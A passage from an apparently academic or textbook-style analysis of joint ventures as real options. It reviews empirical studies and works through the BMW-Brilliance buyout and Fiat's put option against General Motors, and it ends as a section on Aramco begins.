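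Kogut thought that ventures in concentrated industries often serve to hold back output and avoid price wars, or to let a firm withdraw gradually from a business it can no longer run alone. His example is the power-generation venture between the Swiss-Swedish engineering group Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) and the American company Westinghouse. The industry was mature, and he argued that it would be better off if one partner took over the operation than if both built capacity separately.

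Kogut found, however, that acquisitions followed unexpected growth. If shake-outs explained most of them, they should have followed disappointing sales, when an industry has too many plants. Shake-outs therefore cannot explain all the acquisitions, but the result for concentrated industries suggests that they explain some. The sample probably includes both firms that bought to expand and firms that bought so that a weaker partner could leave.

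Another possibility is that managers are short-sighted and buy because last year was good. Managers who looked only at the latest figures would be as impressed by a recovery from a slump as by real growth, and might buy in the third industry of the table above. But Kogut links acquisitions to growth beyond the trend, which managers can recognize only by looking at earlier years as well. Short-sighted managers should also close ventures after a bad year as hastily as they buy them after a good one.

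A subtler version of this explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that managers may be quick to believe good news and slow to admit failure. Adner and Levinthal had a similar concern about firms that claim to use real options. Managers with these biases would buy after growth and keep their stakes after a shortfall, just as a patient option holder would. The dates when ventures ended can't distinguish the two, because they don't show whether the purchases were profitable or whether the ventures that survived bad markets were worth keeping.

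Firms in a booming industry may also have more cash and buy more businesses of every kind. Kogut's sample consists only of joint ventures, so it cannot show whether wholly owned businesses in the same industries changed hands just as often after unexpected growth. If they did, having a partner made no difference to how often businesses were sold. The case for an option would be much stronger if ventures changed hands more often, or if their partners outbid outsiders more often.

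### Evidence of exercise and evidence of motive

Kogut's claim is partly about what the partners intended when they formed the ventures, but he tested how the ventures ended. A company that formed a venture only to share the cost of a factory, and bought out its partner when demand jumped, looks the same in the data as one that planned the purchase from the start.

A single buyout is weak evidence that a partner planned it from the start. Suppose half of all ventures are formed with a later purchase in mind, and that in a growing market 60 percent of these end in a buyout, compared with 40 percent of the others. If a venture in a growing market ends in a buyout, the chance that a partner had planned it rises only from 50 to 60 percent. The chance would rise far more if unplanned buyouts were rare, but they may well be common. Roy Chowdhury and Roy Chowdhury cite a survey by the consulting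 firm McKinsey of more than 200 alliances around the world, in which over 80 percent of those that ended did so when one partner sold its share to the other.

Kogut did not think the option was the only motive for joint ventures. In Chief Executive he named the most common motives as fear, profit and learning. Fear meant worry that a supplier or customer would exploit a long-term contract, which a venture reduces by making both sides put money at risk. Profit could come from softer competition as well as from lower costs or new products. His example of learning was a venture in which Sweden's Ericsson contributed telephone-switch technology and the American company Honeywell contributed knowledge of the software office customers wanted. Any of these ventures could end in a buyout after the market grew, even if neither partner had expected it.

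Iriyama points out that Kogut did not examine which partner bought and which sold. Even if every buyer had planned its purchase, that would explain only why one of the two partners joined the venture. The seller may have wanted an exit or a share in the growth, or may have hoped to buy and changed its mind at the price on offer.

Evidence from the time of signing would be more direct. If a firm accepts worse terms in exchange for a right to buy, or its board approves a venture that would be unprofitable without later expansion, the option was clearly part of the reason for joining. Another approach, used in several later studies, is to look for patterns across many firms, such as whether ventures are more common where uncertainty is greater.

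The contract between ABB and Westinghouse is evidence of this more direct kind. Chief Executive reports that it gave ABB a call option on the venture and Westinghouse a put option, so both companies had considered a sale before they began. Kogut saw the venture as a likely divestiture by Westinghouse, but he could only suggest two possible reasons why Westinghouse had not sold at the start. It may not yet have been able to commit itself to leaving, or it may have stayed to help until ABB could run the American business alone.

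## What later studies of joint ventures found

If firms form ventures to hold options, they should take partial stakes more often when the future is uncertain. Folta (1995), in *Sovereignty conditions and governance modes*, studied this choice in 451 biotechnology deals from 1984 to 1992. The investor bought control of a research firm in 54 percent of the deals, took a minority stake in 36 percent, and set up a joint venture with the firm in 10 percent. Folta measured uncertainty by how much share prices in the same branch of biotechnology had varied over the previous 26 weeks, much as traders do to price options.

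Folta's earlier work found that firms prefer a partial stake once uncertainty is high enough, even though uncertainty also makes a shared business harder to manage. The 1995 paper found that the influence of option value differed between domestic and cross-border deals. Folta had expected it to be weaker across borders, where firms have other reasons to take a local partner, such as unfamiliar customs and the risk of expropriation. Most later studies cover international ventures, so the partial stakes they examine are weaker evidence of an option than domestic ones would be.

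### When partners buy more

Folta and Miller (2002), in *Real options in equity partnerships*, studied when investors with minority stakes in biotechnology firms bought more shares. Like Kogut, they estimated the chance of a purchase over time. According to Li and colleagues, investors bought more when the partner's branch of biotechnology had more room to grow and when uncertainty about that branch was lower. The growth result resembles Kogut's. The newer result, on uncertainty, suggests that investors waited while they still had something to learn, although investors who simply disliked risk would have done the same.

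Folta and Miller expected uncertainty to have the opposite effect, encouraging early purchase, when a rival might take the opportunity first. Suppose an investor can pay 15 for extra shares that carry the sole right to a later expansion, which will cost 100 and be worth either 150 or 50 with equal chance. With no rival, the investor should wait and buy the shares only after good news, for an average gain of 0.5 × (50 − 15) = 17.5. If a rival will otherwise buy the shares today, waiting gains nothing, while buying now gains an average of 0.5 × 50 − 15 = 10. With less uncertainty, such as an expansion worth either 110 or 90, buying now loses an average of 10, so the investor should let the rival have the shares.

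Japanese firms in China seem to have behaved more like the investor with a rival. Liu and Zhu (2023), in *Ownership changes of Japanese affiliates in China*, found that these firms raised their ownership when industry growth was higher and also when demand was more uncertain. Competition in the industry strengthened both effects. Liu and Zhu concluded that the reasoning that explains why firms create options does not apply unchanged to how they exercise them.

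Konara, Stone and Mohr, in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* (2020), distinguished joint ventures that foreign firms bought out from those they left. They followed 459 ventures in China, formed between 1985 and 2010, until the end of 2014. By then the foreign partner had bought out 48 and sold its stake in 62. The sample excludes ventures from times and industries in which the law limited foreign ownership, since a firm that had to take a partner may never have wanted an option. It also excludes 14 cases in which the foreign firm sold its stake but set up its own business in the same sector within a year.

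Konara and colleagues looked at political, economic and financial risk in China, and used the number of partners as a rough measure of the risk that a partner would misbehave. Both kinds of risk affected how ventures ended, and mattered more for buyouts than for sales. Kogut found a similar imbalance. However, a fall in country risk makes the venture worth more and also reduces uncertainty, which leaves less to learn by waiting. Either effect could explain a buyout that follows.

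National culture may also have some influence on whether a firm buys its partner, ends the partnership or keeps its stake unchanged. *International Expansion Through Sequential Investment* reports such an influence among 168 biotechnology ventures and minority stakes.

### What owners gained when ventures ended

A firm that exercises a valuable call option should become richer. Kumar (2005), in *The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture*, tested this using share prices. Firms that bought a venture to grow in its market had no significant gain or loss, while firms that sold a venture to concentrate on their other businesses had significant gains.

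This fits poorly with Kogut's theory, in which the main payoff comes from buying out the partner, but doesn't refute it. Share prices respond only to news, so if shareholders already expected a profitable buyout, the buyer's share price would have risen before the announcement. The seller may also have bargained for most of the gain if the price of its stake was not fixed in advance. Either explanation makes the buyer's option harder to detect, and the second also makes it less valuable.

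Kumar also found that both buyers and sellers gained less in uncertain industries, and attributed this to the flexibility they gave up by ending the venture. Suppose a partner pays 50 for the other half of a venture, which is worth 75 to it. The partner seems to gain 25, but if the chance to decide later was worth 20, it is only 5 better off. In a less uncertain industry, where that chance was worth 5, the same purchase would leave it 20 better off.

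Gains were also smaller in concentrated industries, where Kogut had found acquisitions to be more common. This adds to the suspicion that some buyers there were taking part in a shake-out rather than exercising a growth option.

### Whether ventures add growth value

*International Joint Ventures and the Value of Growth Options* (2008), by Tong, Reuer and Peng, tested whether ventures make the firms that own them more valuable in the way option theory predicts. They started from Myers's division of a firm into existing assets and opportunities to invest later, and estimated the second part by subtraction:

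growth option value = (V − CI − PV) / V.

Here V is the firm's market value, CI is the capital invested in it, and PV is the present value of its current economic profit, assuming that profit continues forever. Economic profit is what remains after the firm has paid for all its capital, including shareholders' money. Suppose a firm has a market value of 100, has 40 of capital invested and earns an economic profit of 2 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that profit is worth 20. Subtracting the capital and the value of the profit leaves 40, so 40 percent of the firm's value must come from growth that investors expect.

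Tong and colleagues studied 293 large American manufacturers between 1989 and 2000, with 2,698 firm-years of data. Growth options made up 43 percent of the average firm's value, with averages of 54 percent in electrical equipment and 12 percent in stone, clay and glass. The researchers counted the joint ventures each firm had announced over five years and estimated how the firm's growth option value changed with that number. They controlled for research spending, debt, the industry's own growth option value and lasting differences between firms.

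| Type of international venture | Change in growth option value for each extra venture (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | Yes |
| Firm owns less than half | 1.58 | Yes |
| Firm owns half or more | 0.02 | No |
| Outside the firm's main business | 0.89 | Yes |
| In the firm's main business | −0.09 | No |
| In a developed economy | 1.30 | Yes |
| In an emerging economy | 0.19 | No |

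The result for minority stakes supports the option theory most directly, because a call is worth more to a firm with a smaller share. On the usual view that a venture's value comes from control, larger stakes should have done better. But option theory also implies that a 10 percent stake should beat a 45 percent stake, other things being equal, and Tong and colleagues found no difference between stakes above and below 25 percent.

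As a group, joint ventures in emerging economies added no measurable growth value, although Tong and colleagues had expected them to add the most because uncertainty there is higher. When the researchers divided the group further, minority ventures did add value, at 1.43 points each, and so did ventures outside the firm's main business, at 0.70. The ventures that didn't add value were therefore mostly those in which the firm held a larger stake or stayed in its existing line of work.

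Tong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the expected premium did not appear. Running a venture where courts and markets work badly is expensive, and the firm may have to keep putting in money, so its loss is no longer limited to its first investment. Foreign firms had also rushed into these countries at the same time. They bid up the cost of labor and materials and then competed for the same customers, which made the options more expensive to buy and less profitable to use.

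The effects are small. The average firm had 2.64 international ventures, 28 percent of them minority ventures, or about 0.7 per firm. At 1.58 points each, these account for little more than one point of the average growth option value of 43. Growth option value is also a remainder, so it includes anything else investors were optimistic about. A firm with good prospects may both have a high share price and enter more ventures. Tong and colleagues checked for this by using firm size to predict the number of ventures, and the effect remained. That check works only if size affects growth option value solely through the number of ventures.

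The study also has no data on whether the firms could buy out their partners or whether they did so. A minority venture might raise growth value by opening a new market where the firm later built its own plant.

### Whether ventures limit losses

Options should also protect a firm when business is bad. But Reuer and Leiblein (2000), in *Downside risk implications of multinationality and international joint ventures*, found that American manufacturers with more international joint ventures did not generally have lower downside risk, and neither did those with operations in more countries.

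Ohio State University's press release on the study, *International Investments Don't Reduce Risk For U.S. Firms* (2000), describes a sample of 332 companies with average sales of $3.3 billion a year. Reuer and Leiblein measured downside risk by how likely a firm was to miss a target, such as its previous year's earnings, the industry average or breaking even. Firms with international ventures were more likely to miss these targets. So were firms with domestic ventures, so distance and foreign law can't be the whole explanation. Leiblein blamed the cost of managing and coordinating work with a partner.

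This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, firms tend to choose joint ventures for risky projects, so they might have had even more bad years if they had owned those projects outright. Option theory predicts that a half-share is safer than full ownership, but not that it is safer than staying out of the business. Second, a company can miss its targets often while making good investments. If it pays 10 each year for a one-in-five chance of receiving 100, it gains 10 a year on average but loses money four years in five.

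Even so, the result counts against the common claim that holding several ventures makes a company safer. Unlike an option on a share, which costs nothing more once bought, a venture needs managers, meetings and often more capital, and a partner that stops contributing may lose its position.

### How often contracts contain options

*Real Options in International Joint Ventures* by Reuer and Tong (2005) reported the figure that Iriyama cites, that about 1 percent of international ventures had an explicit option clause. But *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements* (2022), by the consulting firm Ankura, reviewed the contracts of 81 large ventures and found that 60 percent let at least one partner leave whenever it liked.

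The two figures measure different things. An explicit option lets its holder make the other partner sell or buy. A right to leave at will usually means only that a partner may look for a buyer, and the other partner then has some say in the sale. Ankura counted the mechanisms in the 48 contracts that allowed such exits:

| Right | What its holder can do | Share of the 48 contracts |
|---|---|---|
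| First refusal | Match an outsider's offer for the partner's stake | Over 50 percent |
| First offer | Bid before the partner negotiates with outsiders | 27 percent |
| Tag-along | Sell its own stake to the same buyer | 23 percent |
| Unilateral exit | Sell to an outsider without involving the partner | 6 percent |
| Put, call or buy-sell | Make the partner buy or sell | 5 percent |

Five percent of 48 is two or three contracts, or about 3 percent of all 81. That is close to Reuer and Tong's figure, given how small the sample is. Ankura notes that puts and calls appear more often in clauses that apply only after some event, such as a partner's default or a change in its ownership. Counting those clauses would give a higher total.

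A right of first refusal is also an option, though a weaker one than a call. Suppose B's half is worth 75 to A, and an outsider offers B 60. A can match the offer and gain 15. But A can't force B to sell, and A can't buy at a price fixed years earlier. If the outsider offers 80, A's right is worth nothing. The right may also help A buy cheaply by discouraging outsiders from bidding, since A can take the deal after they have done the work of valuing the business.

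Folta described rights to acquire as frequent in biotechnology minority stakes and joint ventures. His description includes rights of first refusal and rights to develop or license a technology, as well as rights to buy shares at a certain price. Researchers who count all of these will find options in many contracts that have no call options.

Rights that look modest can also help a buyer with a long-term plan. Ankura describes a Middle Eastern defense venture owned 60 percent by a company affiliated with the local government and 40 percent by an international firm. The partners had always intended the local company to own the whole business once it had learned enough. The contract gave it a right of first refusal, so it could buy the remaining 40 percent when its partner decided to leave.

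In another case, three firms each owned a third of an industrial plant, and the contract limited who could buy a share. A buyer needed a good credit rating, at least $1 billion of sales or consumption in the relevant business, and "acknowledged international prestige". When the industry changed and two of the partners wanted to leave, almost nobody qualified. The third bought them out for a small fraction of what their shares had been worth. The restrictions had given the third partner something like a cheap call option, although the contract never mentioned one.

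Most exits do not follow the contract closely. According to Ankura, partners usually negotiate their exit, with the written terms as a starting point. Exceptions include the call option for $2 billion that the Russian internet company Yandex obtained on Uber's stake in their ride-hailing venture. A study that counts only formal exercises of an option will therefore miss most buyouts. Counting every buyout as an exercise, as Kogut's study came close to doing, will include many that no option made possible.

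Lock-up periods also limit when partners can leave. In 44 percent of the 48 contracts, no partner could use its right to leave during an initial period, which had a median length of five years. A partner that gets bad news during this period may be unable to act on it.

### Which kind of uncertainty matters

Researchers disagree about which of two kinds of uncertainty gives a joint venture its option value. Exogenous uncertainty, such as uncertainty about an exchange rate, resolves over time whatever the partners do. Endogenous uncertainty resolves as the partners work together, for example when a firm learns how well its partner can run a factory.

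Cuypers and Martin (2010) argued that only exogenous uncertainty has the effect that option theory predicts. They examined the foreign firm's initial share in 6,472 ventures between Chinese and foreign firms. If the foreign firm has a call option on the venture, more uncertainty should lead it to start with a smaller share and buy more later. They expected this effect from uncertainty about the economy and about legal and political institutions, but not from uncertainty due to cultural differences between the partners, a wide scope of business or the development of new products, because a firm can investigate these and act on them without waiting.

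The data supported both predictions. The second was that there would be no effect, which is hard to establish, as Kogut's weak result on dissolutions shows. Cuypers and Martin's evidence for the absence of an effect is much better than his because they had about seventy times as many ventures and used statistical methods designed to test whether an effect is close to zero. However, their evidence depends on treating the foreign firm as the holder of the option, since the data do not identify the holder.

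*The Differential Effects of Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty*, a 2018 conference paper, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares the value of a joint venture with that of the same business under one owner, in three situations:

1. Both partners could earn the same from the assets on their own, and their abilities always rise and fall together. The venture is worth no more than the business would be to either partner alone.
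2. Their abilities still rise and fall together, but one partner predictably gains more in good times and loses less in bad times. The venture is worth no more than the business would be to that partner alone.
3. Their abilities can drift apart at random. The venture is now worth more, because the partners do not know in advance who should end up with it.

The paper calls the uncertainty in the first two situations exogenous and the random divergence in the third endogenous. It concludes that a joint venture has option value only if some of the uncertainty is endogenous.

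The earlier example of a venture worth either 150 or 50 to each partner gives the same result. Let ρ be the correlation between the two partners' valuations. The valuations differ with probability (1 − ρ)/2, and a sale then raises the joint value by 50, so the average gain is 25(1 − ρ). This is 25 if the valuations are independent, 5 if ρ is 0.8, and zero if ρ is 1. Market uncertainty may still create valuable options to expand or close the business, but a sole owner would have those too.

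Much of the conflict arises because Cuypers and Martin studied the share that one partner chose, while the conference paper is about what the venture is worth to both. When one partner has an option to buy out the other at a fixed price, a more volatile market makes that option more valuable to its holder, but only at the other partner's expense. A foreign firm with such an option therefore has a reason to start with a small share, as Cuypers and Martin found, even though the partners together gain nothing.

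Cuypers and Martin and the conference paper also draw the line between exogenous and endogenous uncertainty in different places. Suppose a Chinese venture exports half of what it makes, and one parent sells the exports while the other imports the parts. If the yuan falls, the venture becomes worth more to the first parent and less to the second. For Cuypers and Martin, this uncertainty is exogenous because neither parent can influence the exchange rate, but under the conference paper's definition it is endogenous because it drives the parents' valuations apart. In *Real options theory in international business*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed more precise definitions because they thought the existing ones were too loose, and they also proposed better ways to test the theory.

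Some of the disagreement is about facts, however. Konara and colleagues found that partner-related risk affected how ventures in China ended, whereas Cuypers and Martin found that endogenous uncertainty did not affect how they began. Both could be right if firms ignore their doubts about a partner when they choose a stake but act on them later. But the number of partners is a crude measure of those doubts. It also directly affects the cost of a buyout, because with more partners the buyer has to reach agreement with more sellers.

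### Whether firms can bring themselves to stop

All of these tests assume that a firm will let an option lapse if the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal objected that a firm rarely does this when it can keep proposing new goals. They would call an investment a real option only if the firm sets strict criteria for failure in advance, and not if both the technology and the market are open to change.

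In the earlier example, a firm pays 10 for the right to invest 100 in a project worth 150 or 50. If the firm always stops after bad news, it gains 15 on average. If it goes ahead after bad news a fraction q of the time, it loses 50 on the investment each time, and its average gain falls to 15 − 25q. A firm that goes ahead after bad news more than 60% of the time would have done better not to buy the right.

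McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004), replied that this definition is too narrow. In their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices and gives the firm better access to them than others have. Besides stopping a project, a firm can shrink it, enlarge it or turn it to another use, and an open agenda gives the firm more of these choices. They agreed that organizations often cling to failing projects, but they blamed poor management rather than the theory and saw strict criteria as one remedy among several.

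They also pointed out that criteria set at the start can use only what the firm knew then. Suppose that after bad news the team proposes a second market, which has a one-in-four chance of making the project worth 130 and otherwise leaves it at 50. A firm with a strict rule stops, and its right is still worth 15. If the firm can tell a good proposal from a bad one before it invests the 100, its right is worth 15 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 30 = 18.75. If it approves every proposal, it gains 30 a quarter of the time and loses 50 otherwise, so its right is worth 15 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 50) = 0.

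A strict rule about when to exit can throw away value, as McGrath and colleagues argue, but Adner and Levinthal are also right that a firm without one may lose more than it saves. Which risk matters more depends on how well the firm judges whether a venture deserves a second chance. McGrath and colleagues themselves cite a study in which Reuer and Leiblein did not find the flexibility that the theory predicted.

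Joint ventures may suffer less from this problem than projects inside a single firm. A team that wants more money for a new goal has to persuade two owners, and the second has no reason to protect the first one's pride. A business separate from the firm's other work is also easier to judge. Tong and colleagues drew on Adner and Levinthal for this point when they predicted that ventures outside a firm's main business would add more growth value, and they found that those ventures did.

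## BMW's purchase of control in China and Fiat's right to sell to General Motors

Statistical studies of joint ventures seldom report the terms on which one partner bought or sold, but company filings and news reports give them for two large deals between carmakers. In the first, Germany's BMW bought control of a profitable Chinese venture from its local partner. In the second, Italy's Fiat had the right to sell its loss-making car business to General Motors (GM), a put option that GM paid to cancel.

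### BMW and Brilliance

BMW founded BMW Brilliance Automotive in 2003 with a Chinese company, Brilliance China Automotive. The venture builds BMW cars at two sites in the northeastern city of Shenyang, according to BMW Group (2022). Each partner owned half, which was the most China let foreign carmakers hold in their operations there. Because of this limit, Konara and colleagues would have left the venture out of their sample.

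In 2018 the Chinese government said it would phase out the cap by 2022. That October, BMW became the first carmaker to use the new policy, according to Fortune's *BMW Is Plowing $4.1 Billion Into Its Chinese Joint Venture* (2018). BMW agreed to buy another 25 percent of the venture from Brilliance for €3.6 billion, which would bring its share to 75 percent by 2022. The partners also extended their contract to 2040.

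BMW completed the purchase on February 11, 2022, after the Chinese authorities granted a license. It paid €3.7 billion, according to Bangkok Post's *BMW takes control of China venture, sees big profit gains*, and Brilliance kept the remaining 25 percent.

### What BMW gained

A partner that buys the rest of a joint venture gains what that share is worth to it, minus the price. BMW already owned half of its Chinese venture and bought only another quarter, so its gain was 0.25V − P, where V is the value of the whole venture to BMW and P is the €3.7 billion it paid. BMW gained from the purchase if V was more than €14.8 billion.

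BMW's accounts give some idea of V. Accounting rules require a company that takes control of a business to restate its existing stake at current value. BMW expected a gain of €7 billion to €8 billion from this, according to BMW Group's *BMW AG acquires majority stake in BMW Brilliance Automotive Ltd* (2022). China Daily's *BMW sees Q1 figures jump after full consolidation of China joint venture* (2022) later put the one-time effect at about €7.7 billion.

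This gain is the difference between what BMW's original half was worth in 2022 and its value in BMW's books. If the book value was B, the half was worth 7.7 + B, in billions of euros, and the quarter that BMW bought was worth half as much. BMW's gain on the purchase was therefore

(7.7 + B)/2 − 3.7 = 0.15 + B/2.

If the old stake had a book value of €2 billion, for example, BMW gained €1.15 billion. Even if its book value was zero, BMW would have paid slightly less than the accounting value of the shares.

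The €7.7 billion was a gain on the half of the venture that BMW already owned, not a profit from the purchase. Most or all of that gain had built up before the purchase brought it into the accounts. This one-time effect made up nearly two thirds of BMW's pre-tax profit of €12.2 billion for the quarter. That profit was 39.3 percent of revenue, or 18.4 percent without the effects of taking control, according to BMW Group's *Strong increase in earnings and margin following full consolidation* (2022).

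The formula also leaves out any improvement that BMW could make only with control. Suppose the venture were worth €15 billion with two equal owners and €16 billion with BMW in charge. BMW's holding would rise from €7.5 billion to €12 billion, so it would gain €0.8 billion after paying for the shares. Brilliance would gain the other €0.2 billion, because it would still own a quarter of the improved business.

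### An option or a conditional sale

According to BMW Group's *15 years BMW Brilliance Automotive* (2018), the partners had signed an agreement that needed the consent of the authorities and of Brilliance's shareholders. The announcement mentions no right for BMW to withdraw. From October 2018 the deal was therefore a conditional sale, and BMW had to complete it if both consents were given, even if the venture had lost value by then. A call option at the same price would have been worth more to BMW because BMW could have let it lapse.

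Brilliance's shareholders could choose whether to approve the sale, but they had to decide early. Borgmann reported in *Milestone in the expansion of BMW Brilliance Automotive* that about 63 percent of those represented at a special meeting voted for it. They gave up any later rise in the value of the quarter of the venture they were selling, but were protected against a fall.

BMW's position before 2018 was closer to an implicit option. The venture made BMW's own cars, so an outsider was unlikely to outbid BMW for the other half. But BMW had no agreed price, and it could not buy while the cap on foreign ownership remained. If a call option would be worth €1 billion without a cap, and a firm sees a one-in-five chance that the government will lift the cap in time, the option is worth €200 million to that firm.

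In addition to the €3.7 billion, Brilliance received twelve more years of income from its remaining share, because the new contract replaced one that would have expired in 2028. Suppose the venture pays its owners 100 a year. Under the old terms, Brilliance would have collected 50 a year for the six years from 2022, or 300 in total. Under the new terms, it collects 25 a year for eighteen years, or 450, plus the sale price.

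The partners might have renewed the old contract in 2028 anyway. But by then the new rules would have allowed BMW to own a Chinese carmaking business outright, so Brilliance would have had less bargaining power. This probably made an early sale with a long extension more attractive to Brilliance, even at a price that turned out to be a little low.

### The terms of Fiat's put

Fiat and General Motors (GM) became partners in March 2000. Under their *Master Agreement* (2000), GM paid $2.4 billion for 20 percent of Fiat Auto Holdings, the company that would own Fiat's car business, and Fiat bought $2.4 billion of GM's shares. They agreed to make engines and buy parts together in Europe and South America, but to keep competing for customers.

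The agreement also gave Fiat a put on the other 80 percent. Fiat could ask for a valuation twice between January 2004 and July 2009. Once it knew the price, it had ten business days to decide whether to sell, and if it did sell, GM had to buy. GM could pay in cash, its own shares or a mixture of the two.

The price was to be the fair market value at the time. If the companies could not agree, four investment banks would each put an estimate in a sealed envelope. Fiat would choose one bank, GM another, and the two companies would choose the other two together. If the lower of the estimates from Fiat's bank and GM's bank was within 15 percent of the higher, the price would be their average. Otherwise the companies would also open the estimates from the two jointly chosen banks. They would discard the estimate from Fiat's or GM's bank, whichever was further from the average of those two, and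 take the average of the remaining three.

This method discourages exaggeration because a company can get a worse price if its bank's estimate is too extreme. Suppose the independent banks estimate $4 billion and $4.4 billion, and GM's bank estimates $3 billion. If Fiat's bank estimates $6 billion, its estimate is further than GM's from the independent average of $4.2 billion, so the companies discard it and the price is $3.8 billion. If Fiat's bank estimates $5 billion instead, the companies discard the estimate from GM's bank, and Fiat receives about $4.5 billion.

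Ionici, Small and Kramer write in *Applying Real Options Analysis to Value the GM-Fiat Strategic Joint Venture* that Fiat insisted on the put, and that GM's executives thought Fiat would never use it because the Italians would not want to part with their main carmaker. The Agnelli family, which controlled Fiat, had long been attached to the car business, and earlier mergers with Ford and Chrysler had failed because the family would not give up control.

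Ionici and colleagues estimate that the put was worth about $3 billion when the companies signed. But they assume a fixed exercise price of $9.6 billion, which is what 80 percent of the business would have cost at the price GM paid for its 20 percent. The actual exercise price would fall with the value of the business. In October 2002, GM wrote its stake down from $2.4 billion to $220 million, according to Tyrepress' *Third Quarter Loss For GM* (2002), although Fiat objected that this was far too low. At GM's figure, Fiat's 80 percent was worth $880 million. The right to sell it would have been worth about $8.7 billion to Fiat at the fixed price, but would seem to be worth nothing if the exercise price had also fallen to $880 million.

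### Why a fair price still threatened GM

Fiat Auto had been in trouble since 2002 because of plummeting sales, WardsAuto reported, and GM was already losing money in Europe. If Fiat exercised the put, GM might pay a low price, but it would also take on the business's debts and losses. General Motors (2004) warned in a quarterly filing that these "could have a material adverse effect" if it funded the business or had to include it in its own accounts. Ionici and colleagues mention $5.3 billion of debt, and pension obligations to tens of thousands of Italian workers.

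Shares in a company are rarely worth less than zero, because the owners usually don't have to pay its debts. But GM might have found it hard to abandon Fiat Auto, one of Italy's largest employers. Fiat Auto could therefore have been worth less than zero to GM, even though the banks put a positive value on it.

Suppose the banks value Fiat's shares at $1 billion, the shares are worth $0.5 billion to Fiat, and owning them would leave GM $3 billion worse off, not counting what it pays for them. If Fiat exercises the put, it gains $0.5 billion and GM loses $4 billion, a combined loss of $3.5 billion. Both would do better if GM instead paid Fiat between $0.5 billion and $4 billion to give up the put.

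Fiat's put could have transferred the business to GM, the partner who valued it less, just as a call with too low a price can. Most of the put's value to Fiat came from what GM would pay to avoid buying the business. The threat to sell was credible as long as Fiat would gain even a little by selling.

The agreement required each bank to find a price that was fair to both companies, which could have been an obstacle if a bank had decided that no price was fair to GM. In that case, the companies had to appoint another bank.

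### The quarrel over validity

GM argued that Fiat had broken the agreement in 2003 and that GM could therefore cancel it, including the put. GM objected that Fiat Auto had sold a majority of Fidis, the business that lent money to its European customers, and that Fiat had put €3 billion of new capital into Fiat Auto Holdings. GM could have contributed in proportion but did not, so its share fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, and the put now covered 90 percent of the business.

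Neither complaint looks strong under the wording of the agreement. Fiat could issue new shares without GM's consent if existing shareholders had the first right to buy them. It had promised only not to sell "substantially all" of the car business, which meant a majority of its assets or earning power. Ionici and colleagues add that GM had the first chance to buy Fidis and declined. Fiat had also kept a call option on the part of Fidis that it sold, and reported that it bought that part back in December 2006. But no court ruled on the dispute, and Fiat could not be sure of winning.

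In October 2003 the companies agreed to delay the start of the put's exercise period by a year, to January 2005, which postponed their dispute. GM kept its right to challenge the put later. Under Fiat and General Motors' *Amendment to the Master Agreement* (2003), Fiat could bring the period forward if GM took legal action first. The delay gave Fiat Auto time to recover, and a recovery would have made the put less dangerous to GM and less useful to Fiat.

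Fiat Auto was still losing money when the truce ended in December 2004. GM began formal mediation, which the agreement required before either company could go to court.

A right that may not hold up in court is worth less in bargaining than a certain one, but it can still be worth a lot. Let p be the chance that a court upholds the put, G what Fiat would gain by using it, L what GM would lose, and c each company's legal costs. Fiat should accept any payment above pG − c to give up the put, and GM should pay anything up to pL + c. With the earlier figures, an even chance in court and legal costs of $0.1 billion each, both companies should accept a settlement between $0.15 billion and $2.1 billion. Even if Fiat had a one-in-ten chance of winning, GM should pay up to $0.5 billion to be free of the put.

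### The price of cancellation

GM and Fiat settled on February 13, 2005, three weeks after the put period opened, so the banks never had to value the business. GM agreed to pay €1.55 billion (about $2 billion), according to General Motors' *Settlement of Fiat Disputes* (2005). The companies ended their agreement and the joint ventures, and GM returned its 10 percent stake.

GM's €1.55 billion also bought half of a Polish factory that made small diesel engines and part ownership of important diesel technology, so the price of the put was less than the full amount.

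Fiat's annual filing for 2004 allows a rough estimate of the put's price. Fiat booked a gain of €715 million, after related costs, on GM's first payment of €1 billion, and expected to book about €400 million more on the rest. The total gain of roughly €1.1 billion excludes the book value of the assets Fiat gave up, which the payments also covered. The estimate is rough because the diesel technology may have been worth more than its book value. Fiat also got back a tenth of its car business, which may have been worth little at the time.

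The two chief executives described the payment differently. Sergio Marchionne of Fiat said that the settlement dealt with the "valorisation of the put option" and left Fiat free to develop its car business, according to Just Auto. Rick Wagoner of GM stressed the diesel engines and said that GM's overall financial returns from the alliance would be favorable. He may have been right, because GM had saved money on parts and engineering, but GM also took an after-tax charge of $886 million for the settlement.

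When Fiat accepted payment to give up its right to sell Fiat Auto to GM, it lost its protection against further losses in the business. But Fiat Auto made a trading profit of €21 million in the last quarter of 2005, its first after 17 quarters of losses, according to GoAuto's *It's a profit, Italia!* (2006). Fiat still owned the business when it began to recover, though Fiat Auto might not have recovered in the same way under GM.

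Fiat held another put at the time, which protected it better against a fall in value. It could sell its 24.6 percent stake in Italenergia Bis, an energy holding company, to the French electricity company EDF. Three experts would value the stake, but Fiat would receive at least €1,147 million, less a premium of €127 million. Because of this minimum, the put would become more valuable if the stake's value fell. Fiat used the put as security for a bank loan of €1,147 million. EDF also disputed its obligation, arguing that new Italian energy laws had released it. Fiat exercised this put in March 2005, a month after it settled with GM.

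### When the other partner will pay to cancel an option

BMW could not have used a call the way Fiat used its put, to get paid for giving it up. If BMW had held a right to buy Brilliance's shares at fair market value, Brilliance would have had little reason to pay to cancel it, since it would have received a fair price. It would have paid only if the shares were worth more to it than their appraised value. A put at fair market value is a greater threat because the other partner has to find the money and then either run the business or pay to close it. A call becomes a similar threat if the holder can buy the shares for far less than they are worth.

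Studies of ownership changes can misread deals such as the settlement between Fiat and General Motors. Fiat held a put, never exercised it, and received money from General Motors, which left the venture. But Fiat's stake in its car business rose from 90 percent to 100 percent, so a researcher who looked only at shareholdings would conclude that Fiat had exercised a call and bought out its partner.

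## Saudi Arabia's staged purchase of Aramco

Fiat and General Motors could have taken their dispute to court, but a company whose partner is a government has less protection, because the government also sets its taxes and can take the business by decree. The Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) was in this position in the 1970s, when Saudi Arabia went from taxing its business to owning it.

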